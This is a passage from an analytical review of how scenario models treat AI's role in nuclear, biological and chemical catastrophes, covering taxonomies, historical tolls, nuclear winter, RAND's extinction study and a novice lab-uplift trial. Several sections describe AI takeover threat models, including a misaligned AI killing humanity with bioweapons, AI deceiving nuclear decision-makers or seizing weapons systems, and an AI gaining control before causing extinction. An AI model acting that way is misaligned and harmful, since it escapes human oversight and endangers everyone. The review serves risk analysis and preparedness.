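Mengesha and colleagues studied which abilities a government would need in an AI crisis. All five authors belonged to Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce. They received no direct funding and did not have enough working hours to complete their full plan. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. The team argues that this approach fails for AI because forecasts disagree so widely. They cite an earlier failure in the UK, where an influenza pandemic topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020 but the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. The team therefore looked for abilities that would help in many different crises, which required a varied collection of scenarios.

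The collection has four threat classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI and biology, and AI and cyberattacks. Within each class, the team sampled scenarios along three yes-or-no axes. For biology, the axes are intent (whether some actor aims at the outcome), legitimacy (whether the actor has authority to use the capability for that purpose) and concentration (whether few or many have access to it). A terrorist attack prepared with a freely available model would be intended, illegitimate and diffuse. An accident with an organism that a licensed laboratory designed on a restricted system would be unintended, legitimate and concentrated.

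Three axes give eight combinations per class and 32 in all. The paper counts 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations seem to have no scenario. Biology also has no axis for autonomy, which is whether a human approves the decisive action or an AI system takes it alone. An AI system that released a pathogen on its own would presumably count as loss of control. The axes for that class are concentration, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has repeatedly improved itself. None of them would distinguish releasing a pathogen from sabotaging power stations.

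The team planned to judge 65 government capabilities against the 28 scenarios, a total of 1,820 combinations. Each capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. Raters first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then grade its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and used its own members as raters instead of outside experts.

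In these ratings, governments seemed better able to improvise a response to biological crises than to concentration of power or loss of control. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was 38 percent for biology and 36 percent for cyberattacks, against 57 percent for concentration of power and 62 percent for loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios made 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, while biological scenarios made few indispensable. The biological scenarios also called for none of the four measures that cut off computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. That makes sense if an outbreak has already begun, since switching off the model that helped the attacker would not stop the disease.

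The most important finding for scenario design is that the number of indispensable capabilities varied about as much within a class as between classes. Mengesha and colleagues infer that most of the information planners need may come from the axes rather than the class labels. If so, a government would learn less from knowing that a crisis involves biology than from knowing whether someone caused it deliberately and how many people have access to the same tools. An analyst might then do better to describe attacks by intent and access than to add a category for every weapon.

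The evidence for this is very weak, and the team describes its numbers as illustrative. The 28 scenarios are divided into four classes, so each class has only about seven. The team chose scenarios to be as different as possible within a class, which produced some of the variation it found. To show that the axes explain this variation, the team would have to compare scenarios along them, such as intended with unintended ones, and rule out inconsistent rating as the cause. A class label can also be informative when the members of the class vary a lot, as the different gaps for biology and loss of control suggest. The study has no chemical or nuclear class, so it can't show whether those weapons need different preparations from biological ones.

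The missing classes also affect which capabilities look important. The paper cites the United States as a warning: 12 of its 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it. The paper weights its own scenarios equally and acknowledges that the choice of scenarios then acts as a hidden weighting. Without a nuclear class, for example, a communication line between nuclear commanders would be unlikely to score well unless a scenario about cyberattacks or power happened to include a nuclear crisis. The team preferred classes with a clear trigger or tangible harm, and a nuclear strike has both, so the omission probably reflects which AI dangers its sources emphasize.

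The paper's most reusable idea may be its check of each scenario against the five GO-Science futures. The team recorded whether each scenario could happen in each future as written, only in a weaker form, or not at all. Every scenario fitted at least two futures, and most suited "Take-Off" better than "Slow Burn". The method resembles Ritchey's pairwise check, which also has a middle rating, but it compares whole events with whole futures. It needs only 145 judgements for 29 scenarios, and an analyst could apply it to nuclear and chemical events without rebuilding either study.

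### Separating military escalation from misuse

Sienicki and Sienicki's paper describes broad pathways to catastrophe, including infrastructure failure, economic disruption, concentration of power and military escalation. Under military escalation, they worry about strategic weapons, a term that usually means long-range nuclear arms. AI may leave leaders less time to check a warning, and automated systems, human decisions and poor information may then together cause a conflict that no AI system decided to start. In biological and chemical misuse, by contrast, an AI system may follow its instructions perfectly while increasing the abilities of a user who already intends harm.

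This division has a practical advantage over a single CBRN category because it separates problems with different remedies. Leaders in a nuclear crisis need time to verify and deliberate. The paper lists access to models, laboratory practice, screening, monitoring and the public-health response as places to act against biological and chemical misuse. But the division assumes a typical use for each weapon. A state that used a biological weapon in a war would fit both classes, and a terrorist group with a nuclear weapon would fit neither well. The paper describes its classes as overlapping and incomplete, so an analyst could not use them as the states of an ordinary dimension.

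Overlap also matters for adding up harm. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that expected losses, meaning each loss multiplied by its probability, can be added even when events depend on one another:

E[L₁ + L₂] = E[L₁] + E[L₂]

Suppose a biological attack and a nuclear exchange each have a one-in-ten chance and would each cause 100 units of loss. The expected total loss is 20 units whether the events are independent or always occur together. But the chance of suffering both is one in a hundred if they are independent and one in ten if they always coincide, so the total doesn't show how likely a double disaster is. The total is also wrong if the analyst estimated the nuclear risk in isolation and a biological attack would raise it. The paper has a separate class for such compound failures, which at least reminds the reader to look for them, but the analyst must still work out which weapons might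 be linked and how.

### Weapons as a means in other scenarios

In Chin's pathway for sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that it creates biological weapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. The pathway involves the same kind of weapon as the CBRN flowchart, but its remedies differ and come mainly at the start, for example halting development when AI comes close to dangerous levels of automated research. Checks on customers would not help much when the attacker is the developer's own system.

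The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In one of its two endings, the developers race ahead with an AI system they can't trust, and it kills most of humanity with biological weapons. In the other, they slow down and regain control, and that attack never happens. The ending depends on a decision about the pace of AI development. The biological weapon appears only after the outcome is largely settled, so a separate weapons dimension would add little to the story.

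"Take-Off" is less specific about the means. In its outlook to 2040, GO-Science warns that AI systems could use cyber or dual-use scientific capabilities, or manipulate powerful people, to keep or gain power. The means can be a poor basis for classifying scenarios, because a capable system that could not get a biological weapon might try something else. Better pandemic defences would then change the method of attack without preventing a takeover. The weapon is still worth recording, because a reader who sees only "loss of control" may not notice that disease surveillance or vaccines could save lives.

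These stories are weak evidence. Chin's pathway follows a work of fiction, and the paper notes that arguments about sudden loss of control rarely specify the physical steps to extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter standard that requires support for each step. Under that standard, an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention would fail and why no scattered population would survive or adapt. A story about a biological weapon can show what someone has in mind, but a coherent sequence of events is not enough to meet the standard.

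Martin examines how human decisions about AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, leaving AI takeover aside. The report uses a series of questions to sort outcomes, classifying human extinction caused by AI-driven weapons as "War" if they were used in a war and as "Decay" if they were used in another setting. "Decay" also covers the gradual weakening of society. Biological weapons appear in the illustrative stories for both categories. In "60 Second War", they are part of an arms race between the United States and China, along with drone swarms and futuristic nuclear weapons. In "21st Century Visigoths", terrorists get hold of them as dangerous technology spreads.

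Sorting by setting shows whom a government has to deter, since a rival state and a terrorist group respond to different threats. It also puts attacks that might call for the same medical response into different categories. Martin partly makes up for this separation with a list of eight weapons technologies. The list places biological weapons and cyberattacks in the near term, automated strategic command and control in the intermediate term, and advanced nuclear arms in the long term, and it omits chemical weapons. Someone who searched the list for "nuclear" might conclude that the danger is remote, although the "War" category includes a nuclear war provoked by AI monitoring. Martin considers war the biggest threat overall, but openly says that the report's scores for likelihood and severity are based on intuition.

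In an older paper, *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) argue that different catastrophes dominate at different levels of AI. According to Chin's summary, they classify risks by the level of AI (narrow, young or mature) and, separately, by the source of the action (humans, an AI system, the relationship between the two, many agents or none). A terrorist who uses a narrow AI tool to make a biological weapon would therefore fall into a different category from a mature AI system that makes one for itself. This classification shows how the attacker may change as AI improves, but an analyst preparing for biological weapons would have to collect the relevant cases from several categories.

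## How nuclear, biological and chemical outcomes differ

The studies in the previous section mostly sort weapons by who causes the harm or in what setting. A model also has to represent what happens after someone uses a weapon, and the effects of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have little in common. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people within days, while a contagious disease can take months to spread around the world. The harm from a chemical attack mostly stays near where it started.

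### Seven properties to encode

The table compares typical cases, and most of its entries have exceptions.

| Property | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can acquire them | So far, only states | States, and possibly small groups or individuals | States and some well-funded groups |
| Main obstacle | Nuclear material | Knowledge and laboratory skill, though experts disagree about how much each matters | Making and delivering enough to kill many people |
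| Where the harm goes | Blast and heat stay local, but fallout and climate effects can cross borders | A contagious disease spreads by itself, and other diseases don't | Mostly stays near the release |
| How fast it unfolds | Minutes to days, then possibly years of famine | Days to years | Minutes to days |
| Whether anyone can identify the attacker | Usually for a missile, less surely for a hidden device | Often slowly, and sometimes not at all | Often, but the attacker can still deny it |
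| Whether retaliation follows | Likely if the victim has nuclear weapons | Uncertain, and probably late | Possible, but inconsistent in practice |
| Whether recovery is possible | Yes after a single strike, disputed after a large war | Yes after every pandemic so far, uncertain for an engineered one | Yes for the society, though many survivors have lasting injuries |

Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, according to *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American essay by Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation. No group outside government is known to have built or acquired one. Smaller actors have used chemical and biological weapons. The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo made a nerve agent and killed people with it in the 1990s, and the FBI concluded that a single US Army scientist had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. These cases don't show that anyone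 could do the same, because Aum had trained chemists and plenty of money, and the scientist worked in a government laboratory.

For nuclear weapons, the main obstacle is the material, which takes large facilities to produce and which governments guard and inspect. Experts disagree more about the main obstacle to biological weapons. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a discussion among five of its researchers, Jeff Alstott argues that knowledge has historically been the barrier and that an attacker no longer needs much specialised material or expensive equipment. Bajema and Zarka give more weight to physical work. They describe all three kinds of weapon as dependent on materials, facilities and human expertise, and sum up AI's effect on biological weapons as "New Efficiencies, Old Hurdles". If Alstott is right, a biological attack depends heavily on what AI can teach people, so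 a biological dimension would constrain the AI dimensions of a scenario model much more than a nuclear one would. Alstott extends his argument to chemical and nuclear weapons, but the argument is weaker for nuclear weapons because someone who knows how to build one still has to get the material.

Some biological weapons are contagious, unlike everything else in the table. After a chemical attack or a single nuclear explosion, the attacker has to strike again to harm people elsewhere. A contagious disease can spread without any further decision, and it can reach the attacker's own country. That risk deters some attackers, but not those who want to kill indiscriminately. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the 2001 anthrax letters resembled a poisoning more than an epidemic. A dimension with a single state for "biological attack" would group contagious and non-contagious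 attacks together.

The speed of an attack determines who can influence the result. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a few people may have to decide on a response within minutes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a Soviet submarine near Cuba in 1962 whose nuclear torpedo could be launched if the captain and the political officer both agreed. The commander of the flotilla happened to be on board and prevented the launch. A pandemic gives governments months to close borders, treat patients and develop vaccines, as they did with COVID-19. In a scenario, the death toll from a biological attack can therefore vary widely depending on how governments respond after they detect it.

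Governments can usually trace a missile to its launch site, but they may struggle to identify who started a disease outbreak. The FBI needed more than eight years to close its investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters. The suspect had died before trial, and in 2011 a panel of the US National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. States can also hide accidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for years. Investigators can often confirm a chemical attack quickly but have more trouble proving who ordered it. In 2013 UN inspectors confirmed the use of a nerve agent near Damascus, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had used it.

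Retaliation depends on whether the victim can identify the attacker and on what the victim can do. Japan could not respond in kind in 1945, but a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state today could start an exchange, and that prospect discourages attacks. A biological attack might bring no retaliation, or retaliation against the wrong country. Responses to chemical attacks have varied. Iraq used chemical weapons repeatedly against Iran in the 1980s and faced few consequences, while the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase in 2017 after a chemical attack that it blamed on the Syrian government. A model that assigns the same chance of escalation to every use of a weapon would therefore be wrong for all three kinds.

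People rebuilt Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and societies have survived every pandemic in history. Recovery from a much larger catastrophe is harder to judge. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. A catastrophe could fall short of that demanding standard and civilisation might still not recover. Rodriguez, who studied the collapse of civilisation for the Forethought Foundation, describes her research as a first step. An analyst who includes a state such as "civilisation recovers" relies mostly on judgement.

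### The historical record

Deliberate attacks have killed far fewer people than the worst pandemics. The table gives common estimates, several of which historians dispute.

| Event | Kind | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | Nuclear attack | About 110,000 to 210,000 by the end of the year |
| Gas in the First World War | Chemical warfare between states | About 90,000 |
| Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | Chemical attack by a state on civilians | About 3,200 to 5,000 |
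| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Chemical attack by a group | 13, and another victim who died in 2020 |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Biological attack, apparently by one person | 5 |
| Influenza pandemic, 1918 to 1920 | Natural pandemic | About 17 million to 100 million |
| COVID-19, 2020 and 2021 | Pandemic of disputed origin | About 15 million |

The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the only nuclear weapons used in war, so there is almost no historical evidence about an exchange between nuclear powers. The deaths are hard to count, even though what happened is well known, because the cities had uncertain populations and had lost many of their records. Estimates range widely, with American figures from the 1940s at the low end and later work by a mostly Japanese group of researchers at the high end.

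Accidents and false alarms add some information about how a nuclear war could start. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, in an assessment published in October 2026. None led to a nuclear explosion in war. This could mean that the safeguards work or that the world has been lucky, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which.

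States have used chemical weapons far more often than nuclear or biological ones, which makes their limits easier to see. In the First World War, several industrial powers used gas for more than three years. It injured more than a million people but caused only about 1% of the war's military deaths. The attack on Halabja was much deadlier for its size because it hit unprotected civilians.

In the Holocaust, Nazi Germany murdered more than two million people, most of them Jews, with poison gas. This was the deadliest use of toxic chemicals in history, but counts of chemical warfare deaths usually leave it out. Because the victims were prisoners, analysts can't use this death toll to estimate how many people a chemical attack on a free population would kill. The killings also show that the number of deaths can depend more on the killers' control over their victims than on the weapon. If a state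 or an AI system already controls a population, chemical weapons could kill more than a few thousand people.

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a group outside government that sought weapons for mass murder. It tried biological weapons several times before its chemical attacks, but investigators have not linked any deaths to those attempts. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and sent thousands to hospital. This record supports Bajema and Zarka's emphasis on practical obstacles, at least for the 1990s. The anthrax letters involved a more skilled attacker but killed fewer people, and whoever sent them may not have wanted to kill many. Two small attacks with different aims are weak evidence of what a group trying to kill as many people as possible could do today.

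Japan's biological attacks on China in the 1930s and 1940s caused local epidemics, with a death toll that historians still dispute, but no biological attack has caused a pandemic. Analysts therefore use natural pandemics as a guide to how far a disease can spread. The 1918 influenza pandemic reached every inhabited continent without air travel. It killed 50 million people by a commonly cited estimate, or nearly 3 percent of the world's population, and the same share today would be about 230 million. The comparison is rough. Doctors can now treat many of the complications that killed people in 1918, but travel is faster, and a disease designed to kill would be subject to different constraints from one that evolved.

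### Worst cases and the dispute over nuclear winter

In the largest published estimates of deaths from nuclear war, most of the deaths are from hunger. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and block sunlight for years. The world would cool and harvests would fail, including in countries that no bomb had hit. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* notes that scientists recognised these effects only in the early 1980s and that there is still less research on them than on blast and fallout.

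Lili Xia and colleagues combined models of climate, crops and fisheries in a 2022 *Nature Food* study. The smallest war they modelled between India and Pakistan kills about 27 million people directly and leaves about 255 million more without enough food to survive the second year. A war between the United States and Russia kills about 360 million directly, and more than five billion then starve, about 15 for every person killed by the weapons. The highest figures assume that countries stop trading food and adapt only to a limited extent.

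The main disagreement is about how much smoke would reach the stratosphere. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires after a regional nuclear war and found that most of the smoke stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so the effect on the climate was small. Alan Robock, who also worked on the 2022 study, and other climate scientists replied that the simulation used an area with too little to burn and did not capture a large urban firestorm. Reisner's group defended its result. Nobody can test the question directly, and smoke from large wildfires is only a partial substitute. An analyst should therefore carry both results into the model separately, because averaging them would produce a moderate nuclear winter that neither group predicts.

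Even a severe nuclear winter might not cause extinction. Edward Geist, a nuclear strategist, says in the RAND discussion that today's arsenals could probably not kill everyone, but that a country could probably build an arsenal that might. The Lancet Commission says nuclear war has "extinction potential" this century. These positions are closer than they seem, because Geist is describing current arsenals and the Commission is describing what could happen by 2100, when arsenals may be larger. Anyone writing a scenario set in the distant future needs to specify how many weapons exist before assuming a limit on the damage.

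Estimates for biological weapons depend even more on assumptions. *NTI's Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes an exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington security organisation, ran in February 2025. Senior leaders responded to a fictional scenario in which extremists used AI to engineer a virus that infected more than 850 million people and killed 60 million. These figures indicate what experienced planners consider worth preparing for, but provide little evidence of what a real attacker could achieve.

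Chemical weapons rarely appear in lists of threats to humanity as a whole. The Commission's list of 17 threats, as reported in Business Today's *Humanity's 2100 survival warning*, includes nuclear war and natural pandemics but doesn't mention chemical weapons. It puts biological weapons under the malicious use of AI. The 1984 industrial accident at Bhopal shows some of what toxic chemicals can do to an unprepared city. It killed at least 3,800 people, and some estimates exceed 15,000. Many chemical attacks on that scale at once could kill far more, but the attacker would have to organise each one.

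### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) is useful for comparing the weapons because it applied one demanding test to each case: whether AI could use the method to kill every human being. Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American that his team's starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The team did not address whether AI would try to cause extinction.

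The team chose nuclear war, pathogens and climate change because people commonly see them as existential risks. The climate case became malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberate interference with the climate to cause harm. Treating the three separately made sense because each faced a different obstacle. Nuclear weapons would have to reach or starve a dispersed population, a disease would have to reach people who isolate themselves, and someone would have to manufacture warming gases in secret.

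Vermeer's account doesn't mention chemical weapons. The most likely reason is that their effects are local, so few people consider them a threat to the whole species. Omitting them doesn't invalidate the basic test, because a single convincing scenario of any kind would have refuted the hypothesis. But it means the study can't support a claim that chemical weapons are safe to ignore. The geoengineering case relies on the chemical industry, but the gases would kill by heating the planet, not by poisoning people, so they would not meet the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of chemical weapons.

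The three cases received different verdicts.

| Case | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way for AI to do it | Existing safeguards, and arsenals too small to kill everyone |
| Pathogens | The team could not rule it out or say whether it was likely | Isolated communities would survive the first wave |
| Geoengineering | Yes, although AI's part in it was unclear | Large-scale production that nobody notices |

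The report considered three ways AI might cause nuclear use, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government could put AI into its nuclear decisions, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control of the systems without permission. The report judged that strict safeguards prevent AI from causing nuclear use "at present", but that this could change if governments brought AI into the chain of decisions, according to Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). Vermeer expects some people to survive even if AI launched every warhead. He argues that the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs and that the arsenals couldn't contaminate all the world's farmland.

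Even a pathogen that killed almost everyone might not cause human extinction. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually repopulate the species. To cause extinction, an attacker would therefore have to find and kill the remaining communities after society had collapsed. An AI attacker would also need power and maintenance without human help.

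The report lists four things an AI system would need in every case: the aim of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to keep running without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. Both points apply only to extinction. A nuclear war that began with a false alarm could kill billions of people without anyone wanting that result, and a terrorist group that wanted to start a pandemic would not need AI to keep running afterwards. It would be a serious mistake to read "no plausible way" in the nuclear verdict as a general judgement about AI and nuclear war.

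The report also acknowledges that an attacker might combine methods. As quoted in The Sociable, it says a pathogen might not have to be more than 99 percent lethal if nuclear strikes hit the surviving population centres. Societies that had collapsed would also be less able to withstand a later natural disaster. The separate verdicts therefore don't measure the risk from all three methods together. This is a reason for a scenario model to allow more than one weapon in the same configuration.

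The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on public awareness of such risks, objects in its reply *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an advanced AI system need not limit itself to three methods, and that we can't reliably judge the danger by predicting the plans of something much smarter than us. Its more important objection is that an attacker can take control without killing everyone. The Netherlands, which had about nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. On this view, an AI system that had gained control could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

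The reply identifies a gap in RAND's study, which tested whether a weapon could kill everyone directly. A much smaller attack might be enough to force a surrender. But the Dutch example doesn't show how an AI system would gain power comparable to that of Germany, which had already invaded with a large army and threatened to bomb other cities. One reader answered the Observatory that RAND had deliberately restricted its study to techniques for extinction, and another asked for a concrete strategy that RAND had missed. The author replied that a ruler could order part of a population to kill the rest. That is coherent, but, as in *AI 2027*, the outcome would then depend much more on how the AI system took control than on which weapon it chose.

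### Severity as a separate set of states

The outcome "biological weapon used" covers both the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, and an attack that kills hundreds of millions. "Nuclear weapon used" covers anything from a single explosion in a remote area to a war after which most of humanity starves. Two analysts could therefore mark both weapons as used, agree on every other part of a scenario, and still disagree about whether civilisation survives.

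Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested that 10,000 deaths would be too few for a global catastrophe and 10 million would be enough. Military scenarios often fall between those figures, so *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) uses a precise threshold of at least one million deaths within minutes to several years, across several regions of the world. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki would not meet this threshold, and neither would a war that killed two million people in one region.

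The following scale uses total deaths so that every outcome falls into exactly one state. Its boundaries are partly arbitrary, but the one at one million deaths follows Maas and colleagues.

| State | Example |
|---|---|
| No deaths | A failed attack |
| Fewer than 1,000 deaths | The Tokyo subway attack or the anthrax letters |
| 1,000 to 1 million | Halabja, or Hiroshima and Nagasaki together |
| 1 million to 1 billion | The fictional pandemic in NTI's exercise |
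| More than 1 billion, with survivors | The 2022 estimate for a war between the United States and Russia |
| Extinction | RAND's geoengineering case |

An analyst can also use this scale to see which disagreements matter. If Xia and colleagues are right about how much smoke reaches the stratosphere, a war between the United States and Russia belongs in the state above one billion deaths. If little smoke gets there, it might belong one state lower. AI is the same in both scenarios, so it would be wrong to credit better AI governance with the lower toll.

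Specifying how severe an outcome is, rather than only whether it occurs, can also link it to other dimensions of a model. The earlier calculation with Kilian and colleagues' model showed that "nuclear weapon used" is compatible with every state of AI. "More than one billion deaths from nuclear war", however, requires large arsenals and probably severe effects on food. If the model has a dimension for arsenal size, the pairwise check can remove configurations that combine that death toll with small arsenals. The severity of a biological attack would similarly depend on whether the disease is contagious and how well governments respond.

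Adding this six-state dimension to the version of that model with three yes-or-no weapons dimensions takes a moderate amount of extra work. The number of pairs to judge rises from 1,269 to 1,581, which adds a little over ten hours at two minutes a pair. The number of configurations rises sixfold, to 725,594,112, before the check removes any.

If a shared severity dimension counts only deaths from these three kinds of weapon, the pairwise check will miss a contradiction. "More than one billion deaths" is compatible with "no nuclear weapon used", because a biological weapon could have caused them, and with "no biological weapon used", because a nuclear war could have. The check therefore keeps a scenario in which these weapons cause more than one billion deaths although none is used. The analyst has to remove such configurations with a separate rule or give each weapon its own severity states,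 which makes the model much larger.

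## How AI could affect each kind of weapon, and what tests have found

AI could make nuclear war more likely mainly by changing how governments that already have nuclear weapons watch each other and make decisions. With biological and chemical weapons, the larger worry is that AI will help people who don't yet have these weapons get them. Researchers have tested parts of both ideas. To study the biological risk, they put beginners in a laboratory and gave half of them access to AI. To study nuclear crises, they had language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, play national leaders or advise them.

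### Routes to nuclear use

Nuclear-armed states watch for attacks with satellites and radar. AI could help them sort the signals faster, but it could also raise false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. An AI system learns from examples, and Bajema and Zarka point out that its usefulness depends on how well its training data represent the conditions in which it will work. Nobody has data from a missile attack on a nuclear power, so developers would have to rely on simulations and exercises.

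Real attacks are also so rare that most alarms could be false even if the system were very accurate. If the chance of an attack on any given day were one in ten million, and the system raised a false alarm one day in a million, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real one. This would be a reason to doubt every alarm, but an officer who had watched the system work perfectly for years might trust it anyway.

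AI could also influence the decision that follows a warning. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a leader can keep that promise and still depend on an AI system that summarises the intelligence, estimates what the enemy intends and drafts the options. With only minutes to decide, the leader may have no way to check the system's work.

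In principle, faster analysis gives leaders more time to think, but they lose that advantage if a rival speeds up too and each side feels it must act first. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites James Johnson's argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling that deterrence depends on. It also cites survey experiments in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems seemed more credible because humans had less control over them. If so, a government might deliberately give up some control to make its threats more credible.

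AI could also make nuclear missiles easier to find by combining data from many sensors. Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if enough of them would survive to strike back, so states hide missiles in submarines or move them around on trucks. A state that feared losing its arsenal might put its forces on higher alert, build more warheads or plan to launch as soon as it received a warning. It might do this even if its rival's AI couldn't find any submarines, because it would have to guess what the rival could do. AI may also help states hide their missiles, for example with better decoys, so it isn't clear which side would gain.

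AI's help looks less important for states trying to build their first nuclear weapon. Bajema and Zarka summarise the effect on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". A government with an existing programme might save some engineering time, but software can't supply the nuclear material.

None of these routes depends much on whether the public can use the most capable AI. An analyst connecting nuclear war to the rest of a scenario model would therefore learn little from a dimension for public access. A dimension for how much armed forces rely on AI would be more useful, but the 14-dimension model by Kilian and colleagues doesn't have one.

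### Routes to biological and chemical weapons

AI can help directly with a weapons project only where some of the work involves data or machines that a computer can control. This insight guided Bajema and Zarka's study and explains why biology attracts so much concern. Biologists already store and share genomes as digital files, and some of their newer equipment turns digital designs into physical material.

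A general language model can explain techniques, plan work and suggest why an experiment failed, which could matter most to someone with no training. Specialised design tools predict how a change to a gene or protein would affect what it does. They would mainly help experts, because the predictions are of little use to someone who can't interpret or test them. Beginners far outnumber experts, but a beginner would need much more help to make a weapon. An expert might need only a little, and with a design tool might produce something worse than any natural disease.

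Language models could give similar help with the knowledge behind chemical weapons, although the harm would still not spread by itself. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that software for predicting the toxicity of possible drugs could also suggest toxic molecules, though they showed this only on a computer. Few attackers need new molecules, since states and terrorists have killed people with chemicals that were already known. Bajema and Zarka's more recent study describes AI's effect on chemical weapons as "Incremental Gains, Not A Revolution". That conclusion rests on expert judgement. Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of AI help with chemical weapons skills, and the lack of one is not evidence of safety.

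### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a biology trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI along with the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

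The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, counting only regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. Still, the group with AI had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Those in that group who grew cells successfully also did so about six days sooner on average.

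Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing success by about a quarter or more than doubling it. They estimated the chance that AI helps at all at about 86 percent. This analysis deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance, because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

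The trial's main result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. At the internet group's actual rate, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed an effect that biosecurity officials would care about. The trial is more informative about how hard the work is. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, and both groups did much worse.

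One possible reason the AI didn't help more is that laboratory work requires hands-on skill, which is hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. Another possible reason is that the AI was often wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

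Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested the second explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reviewing the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. They looked at one core task that begins with a planning step, which can be done on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but the notebooks suggested that only 29 of them had a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on part was up to 41 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56).

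This matters for forecasts because better models can fix bad advice more easily than poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope better with badly written questions. But the 29 people with a workable plan may also have been the most able, in which case the others would have succeeded less than 41 percent of the time even with perfect advice. The reanalysis is a good reason to repeat the trial with newer models, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial using them.

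### Other objections to the biology tests

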